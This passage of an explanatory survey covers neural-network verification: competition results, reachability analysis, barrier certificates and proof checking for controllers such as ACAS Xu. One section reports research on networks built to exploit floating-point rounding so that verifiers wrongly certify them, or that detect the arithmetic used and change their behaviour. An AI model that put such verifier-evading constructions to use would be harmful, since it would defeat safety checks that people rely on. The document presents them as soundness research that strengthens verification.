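The 186 answers consist of 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Of the counterexamples, 39 violate the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Only six of the 45 networks satisfy this property, though violating it would lead to a needless turn, not a collision. Three more counterexamples violate the straight-ahead property, all in networks for aircraft that will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. Katz and colleagues had left those three networks out, presumably because no turn is needed yet. A counterexample proves that a network violates a property as written, but someone still has to decide whether the property should have applied.

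### The annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Developers choose the settings for their own tools.

The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks (sets of related problems). The table also gives the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues. That year's main track had only 16 benchmarks, so a higher count in 2026 does not by itself mean a tool improved.

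| Verifier | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | – | – | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | – | – | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
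| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 254 | 955 |

A "wrong" result can be a missing or invalid counterexample as well as a false proof. For example, Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but that figure says little about how it would do on a new network. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the total by searching for a counterexample and then trying CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branch and bound. At the other end is a benchmark of 60 problems about image classifiers, 36 of them chosen because α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds or had failed within 1,000. It solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved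 more than 33.

Developers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck combines most of the known methods. The number of problems it solved was within 2% of the winner's, and it gave no wrong answers.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Papers often state the size of the largest network they have verified. This is a poor guide to difficulty, as four of the 2026 benchmarks show:

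| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but none of the 68 true properties of a network with 275. (The eight quadrotor problems it solved were counterexamples.)

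The size of the input region explains much of this. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If one pixel changes a little, most of the network's ReLUs don't switch between active and inactive, so the verifier has few cases to split. The quadrotor property has only six inputs, but it covers a large part of the state space, so the verifier's bounds are loose.

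The way a network computes its function also matters. One 2026 benchmark, ReluSplitter, takes a network and rewrites it as another that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is then stable and simply outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, because z − 2 ranges from −1 to 1. Nothing about the network's behaviour has changed, yet a verifier now has up to four cases to consider where it had one.

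A useful report of a verification result therefore gives the input region, the number of unstable ReLUs and the time taken, as well as the network's size.

### Mapping where a policy fails

A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to someone who has to repair a policy. If the answer is no, the verifier returns one counterexample, which could be a freak case or one point in a large unsafe region. Enumeration methods instead look for every input that leads to an unsafe output. Marzari and colleagues define this set as

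Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}

where, as before, X is the set of permitted inputs and Y the set of unsafe outputs.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x from −1 to 1, violates the tighter requirement y ≤ 0.4 for some inputs. An ordinary verifier might return one of them, such as x = 0.7. Exact enumeration checks each of the network's linear pieces and finds that y exceeds 0.4 exactly when x does, so the set of violating inputs, Γ, runs from 0.4 to 1, which is 30% of the permitted range.

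Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3SAT. The answer can also consist of so many small pieces that it fills memory and a person can learn little from it.

A cheaper approach uses linear bounds. For the example, CROWN-style lines give

0.75x − 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

The lower bound exceeds 0.4 when x is above about 0.87, so those inputs are certainly unsafe. The upper bound is at most 0.4 when x ≤ −0.2, so those inputs are certainly safe. The inputs in between are undecided. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 and computing new bounds expands the certainly unsafe region to run from 0.4 to 1, which is all of Γ.

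Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance policy that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Of the approximate methods, PREMAP uses linear bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling and give probabilistic guarantees. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds.

| Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
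| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

Leaving the last tenth of the region uncovered cuts the time from an hour and three quarters to under 13 seconds. On a harder task, in which one aircraft joins another in formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 78.7%, while RF-ProVe covered 90.08% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

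Finding 90% of the unsafe region is enough for deciding where to collect more training data or judging whether a failure is rare, but not for listing the states an agent must avoid, because the missing 10% is also unsafe. An over-approximation of the unsafe region is better for that list, although it also rules out some safe states.

### Transformers and language models

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whereas language models are transformers. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention decides how much each part of the input should influence each other part. It computes a score sᵢ for each part, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,

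weight i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

and multiplies the weights by other quantities that also depend on the input. Fixing the state of every ReLU in a ReLU network leaves a linear problem. Exponentials and products of two varying quantities never become exactly linear, however often the verifier splits the problem, although its bounds do get tighter.

The vision transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters, compared with billions in large language models. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. They label about 60% of small colour images correctly. The verifier must prove that changing each input value by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never alters the label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of the 200 images, within 100 seconds each. The designers had already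 removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

None of the main-track benchmarks verifies a language model itself. The closest is safeNLP, which deals with sentences such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes. Each sentence has a set of variants with the same meaning, including misspellings and paraphrases, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains all their lists. The property to verify is that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class. This was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. Where it is true, the proof covers only the small network, and a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box has no guarantee.

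Requirements are also harder to state for agents. Marzari and colleagues point out that a transformer policy acts on a history of variable length, so a requirement has to specify which histories it covers, and a box around one input does not do that.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, with one attention layer and nothing else, to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. The researchers had worked out that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, and they used this to write much shorter proofs that accuracy is at least a certain value. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, though the bounds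 were tighter when the proof used a more faithful account of how the model works.

The main obstacle was noise. A trained model's weights contain many small deviations from the tidy mechanism, and a short proof has to allow for the worst way they could add up. Larger models have more layers in which these errors can accumulate. The theorems are also about average accuracy over all lists, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds in every case. They are real proofs about a transformer, but one line of ordinary code could do the same task.

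### Rounding errors

The methods in the previous section reason about exact numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the answer. In common 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because 100,000,001 gets rounded to 100,000,000. Such errors are usually tiny, but a proof has to hold in every case, including those in which the network's output lies right at the edge of what the requirement permits.

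Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these cases are not hard to find. They searched near the edge of the region where a complete verifier had declared an image classifier robust, and found images inside that region that the network mislabelled when run on a real computer. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

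A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. The bounds then contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that this is not enough, because the deployed network rounds too, and its rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which varies with the hardware and software. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source.

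The same problem disrupted the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and any tool that had reported a proof in those cases was marked wrong. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19. SobolBox was especially prone to such errors because it infers from samples that a property holds, without proving it.

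For 2026 the organisers changed the rule to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the organisers' reference computation also rounds.

A more thorough remedy is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a test set for this approach. It contains 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a safety property known in advance to be true or false.

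### Checking the verifiers

Known answers matter because the competition usually has none, so if a tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a program that always printed "proved" would have received the same full score. ACT may really be that good on transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, three of them on ACAS Xu.

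Two benchmarks check verifiers against known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3SAT puzzles into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45 of them but gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple found none, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

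Tests like these can reveal faults in a verifier but cannot show that it has none. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-ReLU network and the original requirement y ≤ 0.6, the proof could consist of the split on the sign of x from the previous section and the inequalities that show y ≤ 0 in one case and y ≤ 0.5 in the other.

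In each case, adding the inequalities contradicts y > 0.6, the condition for a counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a classical result, guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get an impossible statement such as 0.6 ≤ 0.5. Finding the right splits and multipliers may take hours, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct. It can use exact fractions, which keeps rounding errors out of the proof.

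Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proofs of this kind. Its first proof checker was written in C++ and might have had bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a new checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that the new checker is sound. Someone who accepts that proof no longer needs to trust Marabou's code, only Imandra and the statement being proved.

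Independent checking would be especially valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code came largely from an AI system. The competition does not require such checking yet, but Ladner and colleagues list it as a long-term goal. One obstacle is the size of the proofs. A proof needs an entry for every case the verifier considered, which would mean more than a billion entries for the hardest quadrotor property in the previous section.

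A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the tool read the requirement correctly. Until 2026, the competition's format for writing properties had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the format, and these programs differed subtly. A new version has a formal grammar and shared parsing software.

The last difficulty arises when the network is only one part of a larger proof, as it is for any agent that acts in the world. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of the mathematical proofs people write in it, is the natural place to combine the parts. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down a network may crash the proof assistant. He says that even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and that PyTorch, the usual software for building them, has more than 3,500 types of operation, each of which would need a precise definition.

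## Verifying a network that controls a changing system

Suppose a verifier has proved that the cart's network obeys the rule from the first section: whenever d ≤ 5 and v ≥ 3, it picks −1. The cart can still go through the wall. Start it at d = 5 with v = 3:

- The rule applies, so the network picks −1. Now v = 2 and d = 3.
- The rule doesn't apply at this speed, and the network picks +1. Now v = 3 and d = 0.
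- The rule applies again, so the network picks −1. Now v = 2 and d = −2.

Every decision obeys the rule, but the cart still crashes. The mistake was choosing +1 in the second step, which was wrong only because of the state it led to. From some states, the cart will crash whatever the network does. For example, from d = 5 with v = 4, a cart that brakes every second reaches d = 2, then 0, then −1. Proving d ≥ 0 for a whole run therefore requires analysing the agent and its environment together, as a closed loop.

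### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The ten ACAS Xu properties have the same weakness. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can collide. Their assumptions favoured the networks, so any collision could not be blamed on noisy sensors or slow pilots. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft with the system also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors and follows all advice immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.

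Bak and Tran avoided reasoning about the inside of the networks by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to them. That leaves a finite number of possible inputs, and running a network on each one shows exactly what it does, whatever its size or design. They then worked backwards from collisions:

1. Take every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide these states into small cells by position, heading, speed and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
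2. For each cell, compute the exact set of states one second earlier that could have led to it.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that set, and keep only the points where they give the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, in which case that collision is impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so it counts as a legitimate starting point.

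The search found collisions in less than a minute. The aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the starting points on the original networks, without rounding. In one encounter, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second towards an aircraft flying at 140. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft cannot get out of the way. A longer range might fix this.

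In another, more worrying encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind a slower aircraft that is already clear of its path. Going by their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But the networks advise right turns for most of a minute, which bring the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart. In a third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the number for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

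Random testing would probably have missed the third case, in which the intruder flew at 390 feet per second. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second.

The method can also prove safety. With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no possible collision. But the proof covers only the system with rounding, and it rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. It would apply to a real aircraft only if the designers added rounding to the deployed system, which Bak and Tran expect would usually make the controller perform slightly worse. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks.

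### Reachability analysis

A grid is practical only when the state consists of a few numbers. Most closed-loop tools bound the network's outputs instead, and they work forwards. This method, reachability analysis, starts from a set of possible states and repeats two steps:

1. Bound the actions the network can take anywhere in the set, for example by bound propagation.
2. Push the set through the environment model, allowing every action within those bounds. The result is a set that contains every possible next state.

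If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, every run of that length is safe.

For the cart, let d start between 10 and 12 and v between 2 and 3, and suppose the bounds show that the network picks −1 or 0 throughout this box. Then

v' ∈ [2, 3] + [−1, 0] = [1, 3]

d' ∈ [10, 12] − [1, 3] = [7, 11]

The new box already contains impossible states, such as d = 7 with v = 1. A cart can have reached 7 only by moving at speed 3. In the next round, the tool has to account for what the network would do in that state and everything that could follow. Each step's over-approximation error therefore becomes part of the next step's input, which doesn't happen when verifying a single pass through a network.

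The error can grow quickly even when the system itself is harmless. Take a square of states with corners at (±1, ±1), and suppose that each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the centre. (A weight bouncing on a spring behaves much like this, because it keeps exchanging position for speed.) The corners are √2 from the centre, so after one step they lie on the axes at a distance of √2. The smallest upright box around the rotated square reaches from −√2 to √2 in each direction. If the tool keeps only that box, the next step enlarges it by √2 again, and after ten steps the box is

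(√2)¹⁰ = 2⁵ = 32

times as wide as the original square. The true set is still the same size as at the start.

Better shapes reduce this error. A zonotope can rotate exactly, so it would not grow in this example. Some tools use polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved edges. Others use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error. Both track how the state's parts depend on each other. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and analysing each one also reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables.

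Physical systems also keep moving between decisions. Differential equations describe this motion, and a tool has to bound their solutions over the whole interval, because a car that is safe at each tenth of a second could in principle be unsafe in between.

### One benchmark in full

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks.

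In one of these, an adaptive cruise controller follows another car along a straight road. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which change according to

ẋ = v

v̇ = a

ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The dot means rate of change, c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and the last term is air drag. The car takes about half a second to respond. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed, and it outputs c for its own car.

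At the start, the car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away and travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, while the follower is doing 30 to 30.2. The car ahead then brakes with c = −2. For the next five seconds, the follower must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (its own speed)

which at the start means about 52 metres.

All four tools proved this, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. However, the requirement is fairly easy to meet. According to the equations, the car ahead slows to about 23 metres per second within the five seconds. If the follower ignored the braking and held a steady 30.2 metres per second, the gap would shrink by about 12 metres but still be at least 67 metres, which meets the requirement. The follower could violate it only after more than six seconds, beyond the five that the proof covers.

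### What the ARCH-COMP tools solved

In the table, "refuted" means the tool found a run that violates the requirement, "open" means it reached no answer for the full problem, and a dash means it reported no result. Some benchmarks have several versions.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
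| Cart on a spring | 4 | 5–20 s | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved | proved | proved | – |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 10 s | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved | proved | proved | refuted |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4–1 s | 1 refuted, 1 open | 1 proved, 1 refuted | 1 proved, 1 refuted | – |
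| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted | refuted | refuted | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved | proved | proved | conflicting |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | proved | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | open | – | open | – |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved, 1 open | 1 proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | open | open | – | – |

immrax solves a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. That is why it refuted the single pendulum, which the other three proved. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list its result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

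The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and at most a thousand neurons. Two layers of 64 neurons is typical. The time limits on the requirements are also short, from under half a second to 40 seconds.

No tool solved the docking or cart-pole benchmark as stated. In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the requirement non-linear. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states it computed grew uncontrollably. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and error can accumulate at each one. CORA could prove the requirement only when each range of starting values was shrunk to 40% of its width.

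CORA took 33 seconds to verify the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges of six variables were each a hundred times narrower, which reduced the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume. The 2026 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

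### Barrier certificates

Following a system for longer makes reachability analysis harder, and it never covers unlimited time. A different kind of proof does. A cart at speed v that brakes every second travels

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

before it stops. Define B as the distance left over:

B(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2

If B is zero or more, the cart can still stop in time. If every decision keeps it that way, the cart never hits the wall, so B ≥ 0 is an invariant. A function that establishes an invariant like this is a barrier certificate. Writing x for the state and x' for the next state under the policy, the conditions are

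B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x') ≥ 0

For the cart, the second condition holds because B is never larger than d. The third becomes a condition on a single decision. Substituting d' = d − v' gives

B(d', v') = d − v' − v'(v' − 1)/2 = d − v'(v' + 1)/2

so the network must always choose a speed v' for which v'(v' + 1)/2 ≤ d. The fatal choice at the start of this section fails this test. At d = 3 it raised the speed to 3, and 3 × 4/2 = 6 is more than 3. Braking always passes if B was at least zero beforehand. A verifier that looks at one decision at a time can therefore prove safety for unlimited time after all, provided someone supplies the right rule to check.

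Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take such rules from earlier work in control engineering. Engineers first describe which actions are allowed in each state, then use a theorem prover to prove that any controller that takes only allowed actions is safe indefinitely. This proof can handle continuous motion. Engineers must then show that the network's action is allowed in every state that satisfies the invariant.

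Such rules usually contain squares and products, as the stopping distance does, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curved conditions between straight lines and pass the result to an ordinary verifier. If it returns a counterexample, they examine the surrounding region, where the network is a single linear function, and use an exact solver to check whether the violation is real. The solver has to handle only the few input variables, not the whole network.

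They applied the method to a set of networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, with 270 ReLUs each and a separate network for each previous piece of advice. When the intruding aircraft was in level flight, they proved that two of eight networks were safe, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes and ignored "clear of conflict" advice. The other six networks were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reversed earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe in level flight.

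Teuber and colleagues also tested a cruise controller and, within five minutes, either proved it safe or listed all its counterexamples. Their result covers a trip of any length, unlike the five-second ARCH-COMP proof, but it assumes that the car ahead never changes speed.

### Continuous time and Lyapunov functions

When the state changes continuously, there is no "next state", so the third condition has to limit how fast B can fall. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. Their condition is that, whenever B(x) ≥ 0,

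∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇B(x)·g(x)u] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here ∇B is the slope of B in each direction, so the first two terms give the highest rate of change of B that any permitted action can achieve. The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero. With α(B) = B, as in the paper's experiments, B can fall at a rate no greater than its current value, so if it starts positive it can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

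A function B that satisfies this condition is called a control barrier function. Because of the "max", the condition guarantees only that *some* permitted action keeps the system safe, and the trained policy may not choose that action. Making the system safe therefore also requires a proof that the policy always picks a suitable action, or a component that overrides the policy when it doesn't.

A Lyapunov function proves a different property, namely that the system settles at a target state x*, such as a drone hovering in place. Its conditions, in steps, are

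V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state in the region

V(x') < V(x) for every state in the region except x*

V decreases like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. For example, if each step halves a number x, so that x' = x/2, then V(x) = x² works because V(x') = x²/4. The region must also be one the system cannot leave, such as all states with V(x) below some limit. For continuous motion, the condition that V decreases at each step becomes ∇V(x)·ẋ < 0.

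### When the certificate is itself a network

Finding B or V by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Training on samples doesn't show that the conditions hold everywhere, so the certificate must also be verified.

Vertovec and colleagues verify barrier functions by dividing the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. On each piece, they compute linear bounds on the barrier function with CROWN, which they extend to bound its slopes as well. They also replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation and a bound on its error. Combining these gives a linear inequality that, if it holds, implies the barrier condition on that piece. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the piece along its longest edge and try again.

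The new method verified all six certificates it was tested on. The largest, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest took 36 minutes and needed three million pieces. An SMT solver for non-linear formulas proved two of the six in about 10 and 30 minutes, compared with 2 and 6 seconds for the new method. The solver ran out of time on two more and did not apply to the last two.

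These benchmarks have only two or four state variables, and the number of variables limits the method more than the size of the certificate does. With 100 intervals per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and 10²⁴ for twelve. Adaptive splitting avoids most of these cells, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. The 22-hour quadrotor proof mentioned earlier concerned a Lyapunov condition with six state variables. The ARCH-COMP tools can handle some systems with twelve, but only for a few seconds of motion from a limited set of starting states.

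### Richer requirements and probabilities

Not every requirement has the form "never reach this state". Temporal logic can express requirements about the order and timing of events. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot:

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The robot must keep returning to both offices, O₁ and O₂, must never be in the conference room C while it is busy, and must visit the break room B at least once. A variant, signal temporal logic, adds numbers and time limits. The cruise-control requirement becomes □[0,5] (distance − safe distance ≥ 0), and each run gets a score for the margin by which it meets the requirement, not just a pass or fail.

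A model checker, like the one Gordon's agents used, can verify such formulas, but it needs a finite list of states and the transitions between them. It turns the formula into an automaton that tracks which parts of the requirement the robot has already met, then searches the combinations of robot states and automaton states. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original. A neural policy with continuous inputs must first be simplified into finitely many cases, and how reliable the proof is depends on how accurately those cases represent the policy.

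Probabilistic model checking also needs the probability of each transition. Suppose the cart's brakes fail in any given second with probability 0.1, leaving its speed unchanged. At d = 1 with v = 2, the cart must brake successfully twice in a row to avoid the wall, so the chance of a crash is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

For larger systems, the tool computes each state's crash probability from those of its possible successors. If the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available, sampling can give a statistical guarantee instead. For example, if 3,000 independent runs produce no crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about one in a thousand. This guarantee applies only to the simulator and the starting states that were sampled.

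### Cameras in the loop

So far the network has received numbers such as distance and speed. If it receives camera images instead, closed-loop verification has to predict the image the camera will record in each state, and no simple equation gives that image. A box that lets every pixel vary freely doesn't help, because most images in it are noise that no camera would record.

One solution is to train a generative network G to stand in for the camera. It takes the state x and a few extra numbers z, which represent things like lighting, and produces an image. Connecting it to the controller π gives

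action = π(G(x, z))

This is a single network with only a few inputs, so the methods above apply to it. The standard test case is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it is pointing.

The proof covers only the images that G can produce. If G learned from pictures of a clean, dry taxiway, the theorem does not cover a puddle or a fresh tyre mark. G may also produce images that no real camera would, and the verifier may then report a failure that could never happen. Engineers can check how closely G reproduces a set of real images it did not train on. This is useful evidence, but it tests only samples, so the whole argument still depends on the unproved assumption that G can produce the images the camera will see.

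### Memory, other agents and unknown dynamics

Many policies are also recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one decision to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Marzari and colleagues treat verification as a search for a hidden state that some real history could produce and that, together with the current observation, leads to an unsafe action. It is hard to determine which hidden states are possible. A box that contains all of them usually includes many that no history could produce, and these cause spurious counterexamples. Existing methods either reduce the memory to a finite number of states or assume known dynamics, and both approaches scale poorly.

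The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots, each with 100 possible states, have 10²⁰ joint states. Checking each robot separately avoids this growth, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough to show that the team is safe. For example, two robots on opposite sides of a doorway can both obey the rule "enter only if the doorway is clear" and still collide, because both may see that it is clear and enter at the same moment.

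Finally, most of these methods assume that the equations of motion are known or accurately approximated, but the way a system moves can change as tyres wear or floors get wet. One response is to verify against a range of models instead of a single one. For the cart, braking might reduce the speed by between 0.5 and 1 each second. A wider range covers more real floors but makes the reachable sets grow faster, until the tool can no longer prove anything.

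## Partial programs: fixing part of an agent and learning the rest

The methods so far try to prove something about a policy after it has been trained. In a partial program, a person writes part of the agent before training, which limits what the agent can do, and learning fills in the rest.

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Their hierarchical abstract machines are flow charts with four types of state. An action state makes the agent act, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the machine that made the call. A choice state has several possible next states, and the agent learns which one to choose. For example, a machine that repeatedly chooses between going right and going down rules out every policy that goes up or left. The designer can leave all,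 some or none of the agent's behavior to be learned.

In 2000, Andre and Russell added features of ordinary programming languages, such as parameters, memory variables and interrupts, which suspend one activity to deal with another. Two years later they presented ALisp, which adds open choices to Lisp, a general-purpose programming language.

### A taxi program with two choice points

Marthi, Russell and Andre, in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, give an ALisp program for a taxi that carries passengers around a grid. This is a simplified version, with comments after the semicolons:

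```
(defun taxi ()
  (loop until (shift-over)
    do (serve)))

(defun serve ()
  (let ((p (choose (waiting-passengers))))  ; CHOICE POINT: which passenger?
    (nav (origin p))
    (action 'pickup)
    (nav (destination p))
    (action 'dropoff)))

(defun nav (place)
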